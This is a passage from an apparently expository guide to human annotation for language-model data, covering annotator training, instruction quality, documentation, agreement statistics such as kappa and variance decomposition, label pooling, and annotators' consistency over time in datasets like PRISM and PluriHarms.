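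In early tests of *Cicero* (2018), a system in which workers debate their answers, many workers didn't understand the basic rules even though they had instructions and one practice problem, so the researchers spread test questions through the instructions. *Multi-Review Fusion-in-Context* (2024) used six rounds of qualification and training to find eight annotators, who then labelled 1,000 items.

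Training on this scale is expensive. *Controlled Crowdsourcing for High-Quality QA-SRL Annotation* (2019) reports that each worker spent about two paid hours in training, plus half an hour of a trainer's time. The researchers trained 30 people and kept 11, so each annotator they kept required about five and a half paid worker hours and 1.4 trainer hours. That expense makes sense for a long project but not for a few hundred labels.

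A qualification test also changes whose judgements the labels represent. It's reasonable to exclude people who can't apply the standard when labels are prescriptive, but when they're descriptive, a test based on the designer's answers removes people who hold other views. The imaginary project in *CrowdWorkSheets* does this on purpose by excluding anyone who doesn't call certain tweets toxic. Its final labels therefore couldn't show how widely people disagree about toxicity.

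### How much bad instructions matter

Workers can sometimes cope with poor instructions. Wu and Quinn (2017), in *Confusing the Crowd*, deliberately worsened the instructions for a task in which workers extracted information from a picture. The worst version broke seven common guidelines, such as giving examples and saying which tools to use, and seven other versions each followed one of them. Fifteen workers did each version, and none of the seven led to significantly more accurate answers than the worst.

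Wu and Quinn conclude that workers are more resilient to flawed instructions than many people believe. But the groups were so small that a result needed a difference of 32 percentage points to be significant, and telling workers which tool to use raised accuracy by 30. Every "better" version still broke six of the seven guidelines, so the experiment didn't compare bad instructions with good ones.

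Many workers forgot to shorten a web address as the task required, and the versions of the instructions that gave examples or named the tool seemed to help. This fits the earlier evidence that extra text helps mainly when it clarifies something annotators would otherwise get wrong.

Long instructions can also discourage workers from accepting a task. The version that explained why work could be rejected had 199 words, about twice as many as the others. The share of viewers who accepted the task was 45 percentage points lower for this version than for the worst version. A designer can keep the opening description short and teach the details in a paid tutorial.

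### What the record should contain

Anyone who later uses the labels, including the designer, will need to know how annotators produced them.

| What to keep | Why someone will need it |
|---|---|
| Every version of the full instructions, with dates | To tell a change of rule from a change in annotators |
| Screenshots of every screen | Layout and answer options affect the labels |
| The order of questions and items for each annotator | To check whether earlier items influenced later labels |
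| How the project recruited, tested and trained annotators, with relevant background | To know whose judgements the labels represent |
| Pay, and whether it was per item or per hour | Pay per item rewards speed |
| The time of each answer and how long it took | To look for rushing or fatigue |
| Each person's individual labels | Majority votes hide disagreement |
| Items that the same person labelled twice, with both answers | To measure within-annotator consistency |

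Two templates cover much of this documentation. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) is for experiments in which people judge the output of language systems. It covers the system, the sample, the evaluators, the qualities they judged and the ethics, using multiple-choice questions where possible to make experiments easy to compare. *CrowdWorkSheets* is for datasets and has 25 open questions, including what the exact instructions were, how the team checked that they were clear, which perspectives the team wanted to include and whether the labels could become outdated.

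The datasheet is therefore better for a study comparing two chatbots, and *CrowdWorkSheets* is better for a training dataset. *CrowdWorkSheets* doesn't cover earlier versions of the instructions or the order of items, so the designer would have to add those. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) points out that researchers can fill in most of the datasheet before a study begins. Doing so may also reveal decisions they haven't made yet, such as what training to give.

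### What researchers actually report

Most published work omits much of this information. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 at major conferences and in a journal on language technology. About 90% reported how they recruited annotators and 86% gave the number of items, but only 34.1% released their guidelines, 24.0% reported annotators' language proficiency and 18.7% described any training.

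The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted these details. Its agreement with carefully checked human labels (alpha of 0.61) was about the same as the agreement between two people (0.59). People agreed less about whether guidelines were available than about clearly stated facts such as pay, so the 34.1% figure is approximate. The sample came from a search for papers that mentioned human labelling in the title or abstract, which may have favoured those that described it well.

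Reporting improved over the period, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no clear jump after the field introduced a checklist for authors in 2022. Papers that used people to evaluate models often based their main conclusions on those people's judgements, yet they reported less than papers that created datasets.

An earlier audit by Geiger and colleagues found similar gaps in papers that trained classifiers on Twitter data. Of the 74 papers that had collected their own human labels, 43% said that annotators had definitions or examples, 15% described interactive training, and 24% didn't say who the annotators were. None of the 11 papers that used crowdworkers reported what they paid. The two audits can't show a trend, because they covered different fields and used different criteria. The earlier one counted papers that mentioned their definitions, while the later one counted only papers that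 released their guidelines.

Missing details make it hard to repeat a study. In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) wanted to reproduce earlier evaluations in which people had judged computer-written text. Fewer than 5% of the 116 suitable papers gave enough public information to do this. The team wrote to the researchers behind all 116, but only 39% replied and only 20 papers yielded enough detail to continue. The most common problem among those who replied was that they had changed jobs and no longer had the files.

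Even after long exchanges, the ReproHum team sometimes couldn't find out what instructions participants had seen or whether the items had appeared in random order. The team chose six experiments to reproduce and found flaws in five. It dropped its original plan and decided to correct and standardise experiments first, then run each one twice and compare the two new results. *ReproHum #0087-01* (2024), a report on one of the project's reproductions, names poorly defined criteria and too little training as known weaknesses of such evaluations. Without the original instructions, a later researcher can't tell whether a different result comes from the annotators or from a different reading of the question.

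### Legal duties and companies' own instructions

Some developers have a legal duty to document their labelling. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers labelling in its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 10 requires developers' data management to cover annotation and labelling, and Annex IV requires technical documentation to describe labelling procedures where relevant. The Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be or require it to include every version of the instructions. The documentation is for regulators, so the public may never see it.

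The EU AI Act originally applied most of its high-risk rules from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Developers can check the amended text for the date that applies to them. Separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began in August 2025. The documentation listed in Annex XI for these models includes how developers curated their data, with cleaning and filtering as examples, but the annex doesn't mention labelling.

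AI companies have voluntarily published some of their instructions, but OpenAI's Model Spec doesn't include the questions and screens that its annotators see. The company's 2022 InstructGPT paper came closer to a proper record because it disclosed that the priorities set for annotators changed between the training labels and the final evaluations. Without that information, anyone comparing the two sets of labels could have mistaken the change of rule for annotator inconsistency.

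## Measuring disagreement between annotators

Even with good instructions, annotators will disagree about some of the medicines replies. If they agree on 75%, the designer has to work out whether that rate is normal for this kind of judgement and what to do about the other 25%.

### Published agreement rates

OpenAI published some of the earliest agreement rates for preference labels. People picked the best of four texts for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) and the better of two summaries for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported rates for InstructGPT, and Bai and colleagues reported them for Anthropic's chatbot.

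Several newer projects have published rates too. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analysed two collections of paired chatbot replies, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In *TaP* (2025), annotators compared 300 pairs of replies. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people relabelled comparisons that already had human labels. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers assessed how well 900 chatbot replies supported human agency. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) collected 400 comparisons of dialogue about dementia care.

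| Project | Whose answers | Question | Agreement | Corrected for chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Researchers with each other | Best of four texts | 60% | No |
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Researchers with paid annotators | Best of four texts | 38% or 46%, depending on the task | No |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Annotators with each other | Better of two summaries | 72% | No |
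| Ouyang and colleagues | Annotators with each other | Which output is better | 73% | No |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with crowdworkers | Which of two replies to choose | 63% | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | Annotators with each other | Better of two replies, or a tie | Weighted kappa 0.27 | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Annotators with each other | Gap between two helpfulness scores | Weighted kappa 0.39 | Yes |
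| *TaP* | Annotators with each other | Better of two replies, or a tie | Almost 80% | No |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | New annotators with earlier ones | Better of two replies | 76–81% | No |
| *HumanAgencyBench* | Each annotator with the average of the others | Score for one reply | Alpha 0.32 | Yes |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | Three annotators with each other | One of three preference labels | Fleiss' kappa 0.52 | Yes |

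Guessing gives 25% agreement on a choice of four and 50% on a balanced choice of two. Correcting for those rates turns the researchers' 60% in 2019 into about 0.47, slightly better than the 0.44 for the summary annotators' 72%. Anthropic's 63% becomes only 0.26, although the researchers suspected that its sample was unrepresentative.

Agreement also depends on how different the options are. In OpenAI's summarisation project, researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs (two summaries from the same model) and about 80% when a person had written one of the summaries. They left out comparisons in which someone had no preference, which probably raised the figures. We therefore can't tell from the table whether annotators have become more consistent since 2019, but it shows that 75% would be an ordinary result for a choice between two chatbot replies.

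Screening annotators doesn't guarantee higher agreement. Ouyang and colleagues also hired annotators who had not taken the screening test, and these annotators agreed with each other 77% of the time, more often than the screened annotators did.

### Separating the sources of disagreement

Annotators can score the same reply differently because one is harsher throughout, they weigh its qualities differently, the reply is ambiguous, or someone makes a mistake. Statisticians separate these sources by splitting up the variance of the scores, which is their average squared distance from the mean. For example, two annotators might rate the danger of two replies from 0 to 10, then rate them again a month later.

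| | Annotator A | Annotator B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply with every warning | 2, then 4 | 4, then 2 | 3 |
| Reply with no dose limit | 6, then 4 | 8, then 10 | 7 |
| Average | 4 | 6 | 5 |

The total variance of these eight scores is 7, which divides into four parts:

| Part | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | The replies' averages are each 2 points from the overall average | 2² = 4 | 57% |
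| Annotator | The annotators' averages are each 1 point from it | 1² = 1 | 14% |
| Annotator by item | If B were simply 2 points harsher than A, B would average 4 and 8, but B's averages are 3 and 9 | 1² = 1 | 14% |
| Residual | Each score is 1 point from that person's average for that reply | 1² = 1 | 14% |

The item part reflects differences between replies that the annotators agree on, including any mistake they share, so it does not measure disagreement. Harshness appears in the annotator part, different weights in the annotator-by-item part and slips in the residual. Ambiguity has no separate part because it spreads out the answers on particular items, so the designer has to look for replies with an unusually wide spread. If each person rates each reply only once, the annotator-by-item part and the residual cannot be separated. A real analysis also needs far more people and replies,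 and has to allow for the noise in each average.

Chew and colleagues fitted their model of labelling error, which has similar parts, to a dataset in which annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another. They found evidence for every part, including differences in how particular annotators responded to particular items.

### Why the annotator's share varies between tasks

In the 20-tweet hate-speech study described earlier, Eckman and colleagues found that differences between annotators explained only 3% of the variation in labels. The share was 29% in *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026). On a scale of 1 to 5, three fluent Bangla speakers rated how well emojis chosen by eight language models captured the emotion in 290 sentences. The annotators' average ratings were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35.

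The annotator's share depends partly on the items. If the two medicines replies were twice as far apart in danger, the item variance would be 16 instead of 4, and the annotator's share would fall from 14% to 5% even though B was just as harsh. The share also depends on the answer scale. A slightly harsher annotator changes only borderline answers on a yes-or-no question, but can mark down almost everything on a five-point scale for a vague quality. With only three annotators, one generous person can also produce a large share, so the 29% is very uncertain.

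Annotators can disagree often even when differences in their overall leniency explain only a small share of the variance in labels. The HealthBench physicians differed little in overall leniency but still disagreed often, so most of their disagreement would appear in the annotator-by-item part or the residual.

### More annotators or more items

Suppose the designer wants to estimate how dangerous a chatbot's replies are on average, and *n* annotators each rate the same *m* replies once. The variance of the error in that average is

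item / m + annotator / n + (annotator by item + residual) / (m × n)

With the variances from the example, three annotators rating 100 replies give a typical error of 0.62 points. Increasing the number of replies to 1,000 reduces the error only to 0.58, because the average still depends on how harsh those three people are. Having 30 annotators rate the original 100 replies takes the same 3,000 ratings but reduces the error to 0.27.

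When the same people rate two chatbots, their overall harshness cancels out of the comparison, but a preference for one chatbot's style doesn't. In the emoji study, one annotator gave about a third of a point more for each extra emoji, while another gave no more for longer answers. The difference between the models was significant in 19 of 28 pairs under the usual statistical test, which takes the panel of annotators as given, but in none of the pairs when Sadab and Sakhawat treated the three annotators as a sample from a wider population. Removing one annotator changed the winning model in two of three cases, and one model's rank ranged from first to last.

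The ranking's reliability was 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sadab and Sakhawat calculated that reaching 0.8 with the same 290 sentences would take 27 annotators. With three annotators, reliability would be only about 0.35 even with unlimited sentences.

### What people disagree about in chatbot replies

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets of preference labels, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of replies, each labelled by four annotators, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, each labelled by three to five. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different replies and at least one preference was more than slight. Preferences diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators had strong preferences for opposite replies.

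The researchers developed a list of causes of disagreement from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then applied the list to 50 more diverging pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
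| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the chatbot is able to do | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. That is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the replies, without asking the annotators. Nearly any two replies differ in length, so a reader can easily name length as the cause even if it wasn't. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other on the causes (kappa of about 0.6). Some disagreements may instead arise because people's choices change over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people who repeated 75 comparisons after three days preferred the same reply only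 68% of the time.

### Differences between demographic groups

Some disagreement is related to annotators' backgrounds and attitudes. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a review of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, cites evidence that people from a community label gang-related language differently from academics, and that annotators' political and racial attitudes correlate with their judgements of toxicity. Moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background did. In less socially charged tasks, such as judging whether two words are similar, demographic traits don't consistently explain the labels.

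Even when two groups really differ, a person's group may be a poor predictor of their answer. Suppose 60% of one group and 50% of another call a post toxic. Two random members of the first group will disagree 48% of the time, almost as often as two people from different groups (50%). So a designer who recruits one person from each group can't treat their answers as the views of those groups.

Group differences may also appear only on certain texts. *Who and What?* (2026) looks for this by analysing up to 19 annotator characteristics and over 300 text features together, including their interactions. Detecting a difference between 60% and 50% on a single item with 80% probability would require about 380 annotators from each group. DICES, a dataset on chatbot safety, was designed for questions like this and has large, demographically varied groups rate the same conversations.

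### How to read a low coefficient

Kappa can be low simply because one label is rare. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots use remembered preferences, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test materials. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%, so kappa was zero. On another question, where they used both labels regularly, they agreed 99.25% of the time and kappa was 0.985.

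The same effect can occur when annotators make mistakes at a fixed rate. Suppose two annotators each judge 95% of replies correctly, whether the reply is dangerous or safe, and their mistakes are independent. They will then agree on 90.5% of replies. If half the replies are dangerous, kappa is 0.81, but if only 2% are, it falls to 0.25. The annotators are as accurate as before, but the low kappa is still a useful warning, because only 28% of the replies that each one marks as dangerous really are. The designer should report how often annotators agree on the rare label, and add more dangerous replies to the test sample to measure this properly.

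Ordered scales need a measure that gives partial credit for close scores. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), pairs of trained annotators gave Korean-language replies the same score 52% of the time and scores one point apart another 31%. Ordinary kappa would treat the one-point gaps as complete disagreement. Weighted kappa usually penalises disagreements in proportion to the square of the gap, so on a five-point scale a one-point gap counts one-sixteenth as much as a four-point gap.

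Correlation can't replace a measure of agreement, because if one annotator always scores a point higher than another, their scores correlate perfectly but never match. For numerical scores, Klie and colleagues recommend intraclass correlation instead. In the emoji study, two annotators' ratings had a correlation of 0.17, which could be mistaken for weak agreement, but their alpha was −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

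### Why 0.8 is the wrong target for opinions

When annotators give their own views, kappa can fall below a fixed cut-off such as 0.8 simply because people's views differ. Suppose 70% of people prefer one reply in every pair, everyone answers carefully, and the more popular reply is equally likely to be A or B. Two randomly chosen annotators will agree 58% of the time, and kappa will be 0.16. For kappa to reach 0.8, about 95% of people would have to prefer the same reply in each pair.

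Better instructions can only raise agreement that far by changing the question from what people prefer to what the designer wants. A designer could also reach the target by removing disputed items, but the remaining data would make people look more united than they are. Klie and colleagues found that 9% of publications with human labelling filtered items by agreement.

HelpSteer2 shows how much measured agreement can depend on the choice of items and measure. The agreement of 0.79 on helpfulness mentioned earlier comes from the published dataset, which leaves out items with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues included those items and got 0.39. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because 0.79 is for individual scores and 0.39 is for the gap between two scores, which is harder to measure reliably.

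For opinions, it makes more sense to check whether the split between annotators is stable. The designer can divide the annotators into two random groups and compare the share preferring each reply. If about 70% of each group prefers the same reply, the labels are a reliable record of divided opinion, even with a kappa of 0.16.

### Majority votes and expert decisions

A majority vote works well when mistakes are rare and independent. In OpenAI's summarisation project, the most common answer from three annotators matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single annotator. If each annotator had matched independently 72% of the time, the vote would have matched about 81% of the time. The smaller gain suggests that annotators tended to differ from the researchers on the same comparisons. OpenAI usually collected only one label per comparison so that it could label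 more comparisons.

Voting makes labels worse if most annotators misunderstand the question, as in the dog experiment by Pradhan and colleagues. In the task that counted wolves and foxes as dogs, nine workers labelled each image after seeing only random examples. For similar animals, 85% of their answers were "no", which the designers counted as wrong. The workers largely agreed with each other, and their answers were sensible given that nobody had explained what the question was meant to cover.

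Adjudication, in which an expert decides the label, can correct such errors if the expert knows the intended meaning. It is slow, so designers often send experts only the disputed items. If three annotators agree on 8,000 of 10,000 replies about medicines, a pharmacist checks only the other 2,000. But the pharmacist would then never see a dangerous reply that all three had labelled safe, so the designer should also send a random sample of the replies the annotators agreed on.

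Annotators can also discuss their disagreements to resolve them. OpenAI's researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, though some may have just given way. Klie and colleagues found that among publications that needed to combine labels, 34% used a majority vote, 14% had someone decide by hand and 46% didn't report a method.

### Modelling reliability or keeping every label

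The Dawid–Skene model, mentioned earlier, doesn't need an answer key to work out who is reliable. It usually starts from the majority answers and then repeats two steps:

1. Estimate how often each annotator gives each answer when the right answer is yes, and when it is no.
2. Use those rates to recalculate the probability of each right answer.

It stops when the estimates settle. Suppose two annotators who are right 60% of the time call a reply safe, and one who is right 95% of the time calls it unsafe. If safe and unsafe replies are equally common, the probability that the reply is unsafe is

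(0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6) ≈ 0.89

so the model overrules the majority.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to preference labels, with a tie as a third possible answer. It also calculates how strongly the reliable annotators agree, so that a three-to-two vote counts for less in training than a unanimous one. The method assumes that each comparison has a hidden true preference, which Huang and colleagues describe as a statistical device, not a claim that one answer is objectively correct. Even so, an annotator who consistently prefers short replies when most people prefer long ones will get a low reliability score because their taste is unusual.

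The model also estimates each annotator's reliability from how much their answers agree with other annotators'. In the wolf task, it would probably have given the lowest scores to the few workers who understood what the designers wanted. For prescriptive labels, the designer can reduce this risk by including replies that a pharmacist has already labelled.

Keeping every label makes it unnecessary to pick a single preferred reply for each comparison. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses the share of annotators who preferred each reply, which preserves the difference between a three-to-two split and a unanimous vote. This method needs at least two annotators per comparison, but many public datasets have only one for most comparisons.

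A handful of annotators gives only a rough estimate of the share of people who prefer each reply. If 60% of people prefer reply A, a majority of five random annotators will choose B about 32% of the time, and all five will agree about 9% of the time. Storing the individual answers, which can't be recovered from a majority label, lets the designer add more annotators later or change the pooling method.

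## Measuring whether annotators agree with themselves over time

When two annotators label the same reply about medicines differently, they may hold different views, or either of them might have answered differently on another day. Comparing annotators with each other can't show which explanation is right, so the designer has to ask the same person the same question again.

Few projects measure whether annotators agree with themselves over time. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported this kind of agreement. More than half of those were about machine translation.

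### Showing the same item twice

In a test-retest check, the designer puts some items back into an annotator's queue and counts how often the second answer matches the first. The annotator shouldn't know which items are repeats, because they might then try to recall their earlier answer or take more care than usual.

The gap between the first and second labelling has to be long enough for annotators to forget their answers, but they don't have to forget the item itself. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 20 other items in between, and a different session where possible. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, two people who rescored texts after four months recognised some of them but couldn't remember their original scores.

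A longer gap also gives people's standards more time to change. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies of this. Li and colleagues (2010) had annotators match words between translations and found that consistency fell steadily as the gap grew from one week to two weeks to a month. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) found the same pattern for gaps from a few minutes to a few days. A consistency rate therefore means little if readers don't know the gap, yet 15 of the 56 papers didn't give enough information to work it out.

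When annotators compare two replies, the designer should swap the replies' positions in half of the repeats. Suppose an annotator who can't tell two replies apart clicks the left one 70% of the time. The annotator will pick the same reply twice 58% of the time if the positions stay the same, but only 42% of the time if they are swapped. The designer can detect the habit of clicking left from this difference.

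Agreement should also be reported separately for each question. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "exchange" or "return". The expert did this three times for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Kappa was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels. In two of the myths, the expert often started the same label one step earlier or later than before. The expert had devised the labels, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the changes, but the labels had names and no definitions. A single average would not have shown that the labels needed more work than the boundaries.

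### Looking for circular preferences

Developers collecting preference labels can also check for inconsistency without repeating any comparison. Suppose an annotator prefers a thorough reply to a terse one, the terse one to a friendly one, and the friendly one to the thorough one. No ranking of the three fits those choices. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, proposes measuring consistency by the share of triples whose comparisons fit a ranking.

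Guessing would often produce a ranking too. If ties are allowed, the three comparisons have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible sets of answers, and 13 of them fit a ranking: six without ties, three with a tie for first place, three with a tie for last place and one with everything equal. Someone who guesses, choosing each answer equally often, will therefore fit a ranking 48% of the time. If 18 of an annotator's 20 triples fit one, the score corrected for chance is

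(0.90 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48) ≈ 0.81

Without ties, six of the eight possible sets fit a ranking, so the chance rate rises to 75% and the same annotator scores only 0.60. For this reason, Amidei considers the measure unsuitable for forced choices. The 48% chance rate is also too low for people who seldom use the tie option. If someone guesses but calls only a tenth of pairs equal, their answers would fit a ranking about 67% of the time.

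The check can miss a single mistaken answer. Suppose an annotator ranks three replies in the order thorough, terse, friendly. Reversing the answer for two adjacent replies swaps them and leaves a valid ranking. Only reversing the comparison between thorough and friendly creates a circle, so the check catches about one mistake in three.

| Problem | Repeated items | Circular preferences |
|---|---|---|
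| Occasional slips | Found, with enough repeats | About one in three found |
| A habit of clicking left | Found if replies swap places | Found if positions are random |
| A standard that changes over weeks | Found if the gap is long enough | Missed if each triple falls within one session |
| A stable misreading of the question | Missed | Missed |
| Judging by a different quality each time | Looks like inconsistency | Looks like inconsistency |

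Annotators often judge inconsistently because the question is too broad. An annotator asked which reply is "better" might judge one pair on detail, another on safety and another on tone. Amidei therefore recommends checking whether annotators agree with themselves only when the criteria are narrow.

Amidei argues against repeats because they take time and money, and because a longer task can make annotators careless or tired. This objection is fair when the repeats come in the same sitting. But Amidei sets out a theory with invented examples and doesn't test the circular check on annotators, so the check is better used to supplement repeats than to replace them.

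### How often people repeat their answers

Abercrombie and colleagues asked US crowdworkers to label 50 items for each of four tasks, then to label them again two weeks later. Sixteen people completed both rounds. The researchers had picked items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the rates of self-agreement are probably lower than for ordinary items.

| Task | Two people agree | One person repeats their label | Difference, in points |
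|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% | 6.1 |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% | 5.6 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% | 14.0 |
| Does an expression refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% | 7.5 |

The least consistent person repeated 67.5% of their labels and the most consistent 81.5%, so the inconsistency didn't come from a few bad workers. An earlier hate speech study by Abercrombie and other colleagues found a rate of 74.5% over a similar period.

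These figures also show how much of the disagreement between people is worth explaining. Suppose two annotators have identical views, but each gives their usual answer only 80% of the time. Each will repeat their own answer 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, and they will agree with each other equally often. By this reasoning, only the difference in the last column reflects lasting differences between people. Of the 33.3 points of disagreement across the four tasks, 25.8 would have arisen even if everyone had held the same views. This split is approximate because some people may have remembered their first answers and so looked more consistent than they were.

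The 68% repeat rate from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* comes from ten people who compared replies to their own chatbot queries twice, three days apart. The rate was 74% (34 of 46) when they had first called a reply "much better" and 59% (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better". Although it makes sense that strong preferences last longer, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance with so few comparisons. The researchers nevertheless tested their reward model only on the strong preferences.

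In the similarity study by Qiu and colleagues, each of the eight annotators rated three pairs a second time, with the replies in reverse order. Across these 24 repeats, the average change on the five-point scale was 0.33 points for overall similarity, 0.25 for form and 0.21 for meaning, and no rating moved by more than one point. This looks very consistent, but some annotators may have remembered their first ratings, because as few as 12 other items came between the two.

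Scoring against a detailed rubric can stay stable for much longer. In *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (Beckman, Burke and colleagues, 2024), an experienced grader rescored a set of students' answers after about seven years, using the same rubric and again giving each answer 0, 1 or 2 points. The new scores agreed with the grader's original ones at a weighted kappa of 0.88, compared with 0.79 to 0.83 between pairs of different graders.

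Beckman and colleagues also trained four undergraduates to use the rubric and had them rescore the same answers after ten weeks. They concluded that well-trained students with a good rubric can sustain substantial agreement with an instructor. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the contrast with the 68% after three days suggests that the clarity of the standard can matter more than the time between ratings.

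### Combining agreement between people with consistency within one

Abercrombie and colleagues suggest reading the two measures together, which gives four cases:

| | Each person mostly repeats their answers | Each person often changes their answers |
|---|---|---|
| **People mostly agree** | The item is straightforward and the instructions are clear | Systematic errors, or a shift in everyone's values |
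| **People often disagree** | People hold different views | The item is ambiguous or difficult, or the work is careless |

Suppose annotators disagree about whether a reply about medicines is too blunt. If each gives the same answer a month later, the disagreement probably reflects lasting differences in taste or in how they understand "blunt". If they change their own answers as often as they disagree with each other, the designer should look for missing context or an unclear rule before concluding that users want different things.

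Disagreements in the similarity ratings collected by Qiu and colleagues seem to reflect different views among annotators. Two people's ratings of similarity in meaning were within one point of each other 81.5% of the time, while the same person's two ratings were always within one point.

Abercrombie and colleagues expect high agreement with low consistency to be rare, since people who answer erratically should agree only by chance. But it could happen if all the annotators changed their answers in the same way between rounds, for instance after discussing a new rule.

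The scheme failed its first test. The researchers sorted their 200 items into the four cases, and 40% were straightforward, 36.5% ambiguous or difficult, 14.5% open to different views and 9% in the remaining case. Two experts then labelled each item straightforward, ambiguous or subjective. Their labels didn't explain the agreement and consistency figures, and the experts hardly agreed with each other on some tasks (kappas ranged from 0.02 to 0.47). The researchers had also expected offensiveness and sentiment to be more subjective than the two linguistic tasks, but the largest gap between people was on whether one sentence follows from another.

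Having only 16 annotators per item may be part of the problem. At that number, an item's measured consistency has a typical error of about 11 percentage points, which alone would account for roughly 40% of the variation in consistency between items. It is therefore safer to use the four cases to describe a whole question than to sort individual items.

### Inconsistent scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

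Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets that use 100-point scales. In PRISM, people score chatbots' replies, and in PluriHarms, they rate how harmful it would be to answer a prompt. Neither dataset repeats items on purpose, so the researchers used software to find similar prompts that the same person had rated.

Scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 such pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and in 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). The PRISM figure is hard to interpret because only 65 of the 136 pairs contained the same reply twice. In the other 71, the person may have had good reason to score the two replies differently. The figure also depends heavily on which pairs are included, since the rate is about 55% in an appendix that uses a much larger pool of PRISM pairs.

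The clearest evidence comes from 44 cases in which an annotator gave different scores to exactly the same prompt and reply from the same model. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. The researchers sorted these cases into four types, based on decades of research on how people answer surveys.

| Type | What the answer reflects | Cases | Example and scores | Suggested treatment |
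|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real opinion, only a wish to answer the question | 25 | "Hello", answered with a friendly greeting: 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | An opinion formed on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
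| Measurement artefact | A misreading or confusion about the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | Fix the questionnaire or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps not a settled one | 1 | Agreement with a user's political opinion: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

The types are useful because they call for different remedies, but the counts depend on the researchers' judgement. They decided that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so they classified all 18 inconsistent scores for greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. Another explanation is that the scale doesn't suit the item. A friendly greeting might deserve 100 because nothing is wrong with it, or 50 because it is nothing special, although neither explains the score of 10. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves suggest asking only whether such replies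 are acceptable.

PluriHarms examined seven pairs of prompts that up to 100 people had rated. The researchers judged three of the pairs to be equivalent requests in different words. For these, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a similar request about suppressing automatic shutdown.

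Judging by the averages, the reactor pair and a pair about software security seem to have different problems. For the reactor prompts, 24.2% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points between the two wordings, and the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7. Many people evidently found one wording worse, perhaps because it mentioned ignoring alarms, so the prompts may not have been fully equivalent. For the security prompts, 22.2% of ratings differed by more than 30 points, but the averages were almost the same (48.2 and 49.3) because individual changes largely cancelled out.

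### The effect on verdicts

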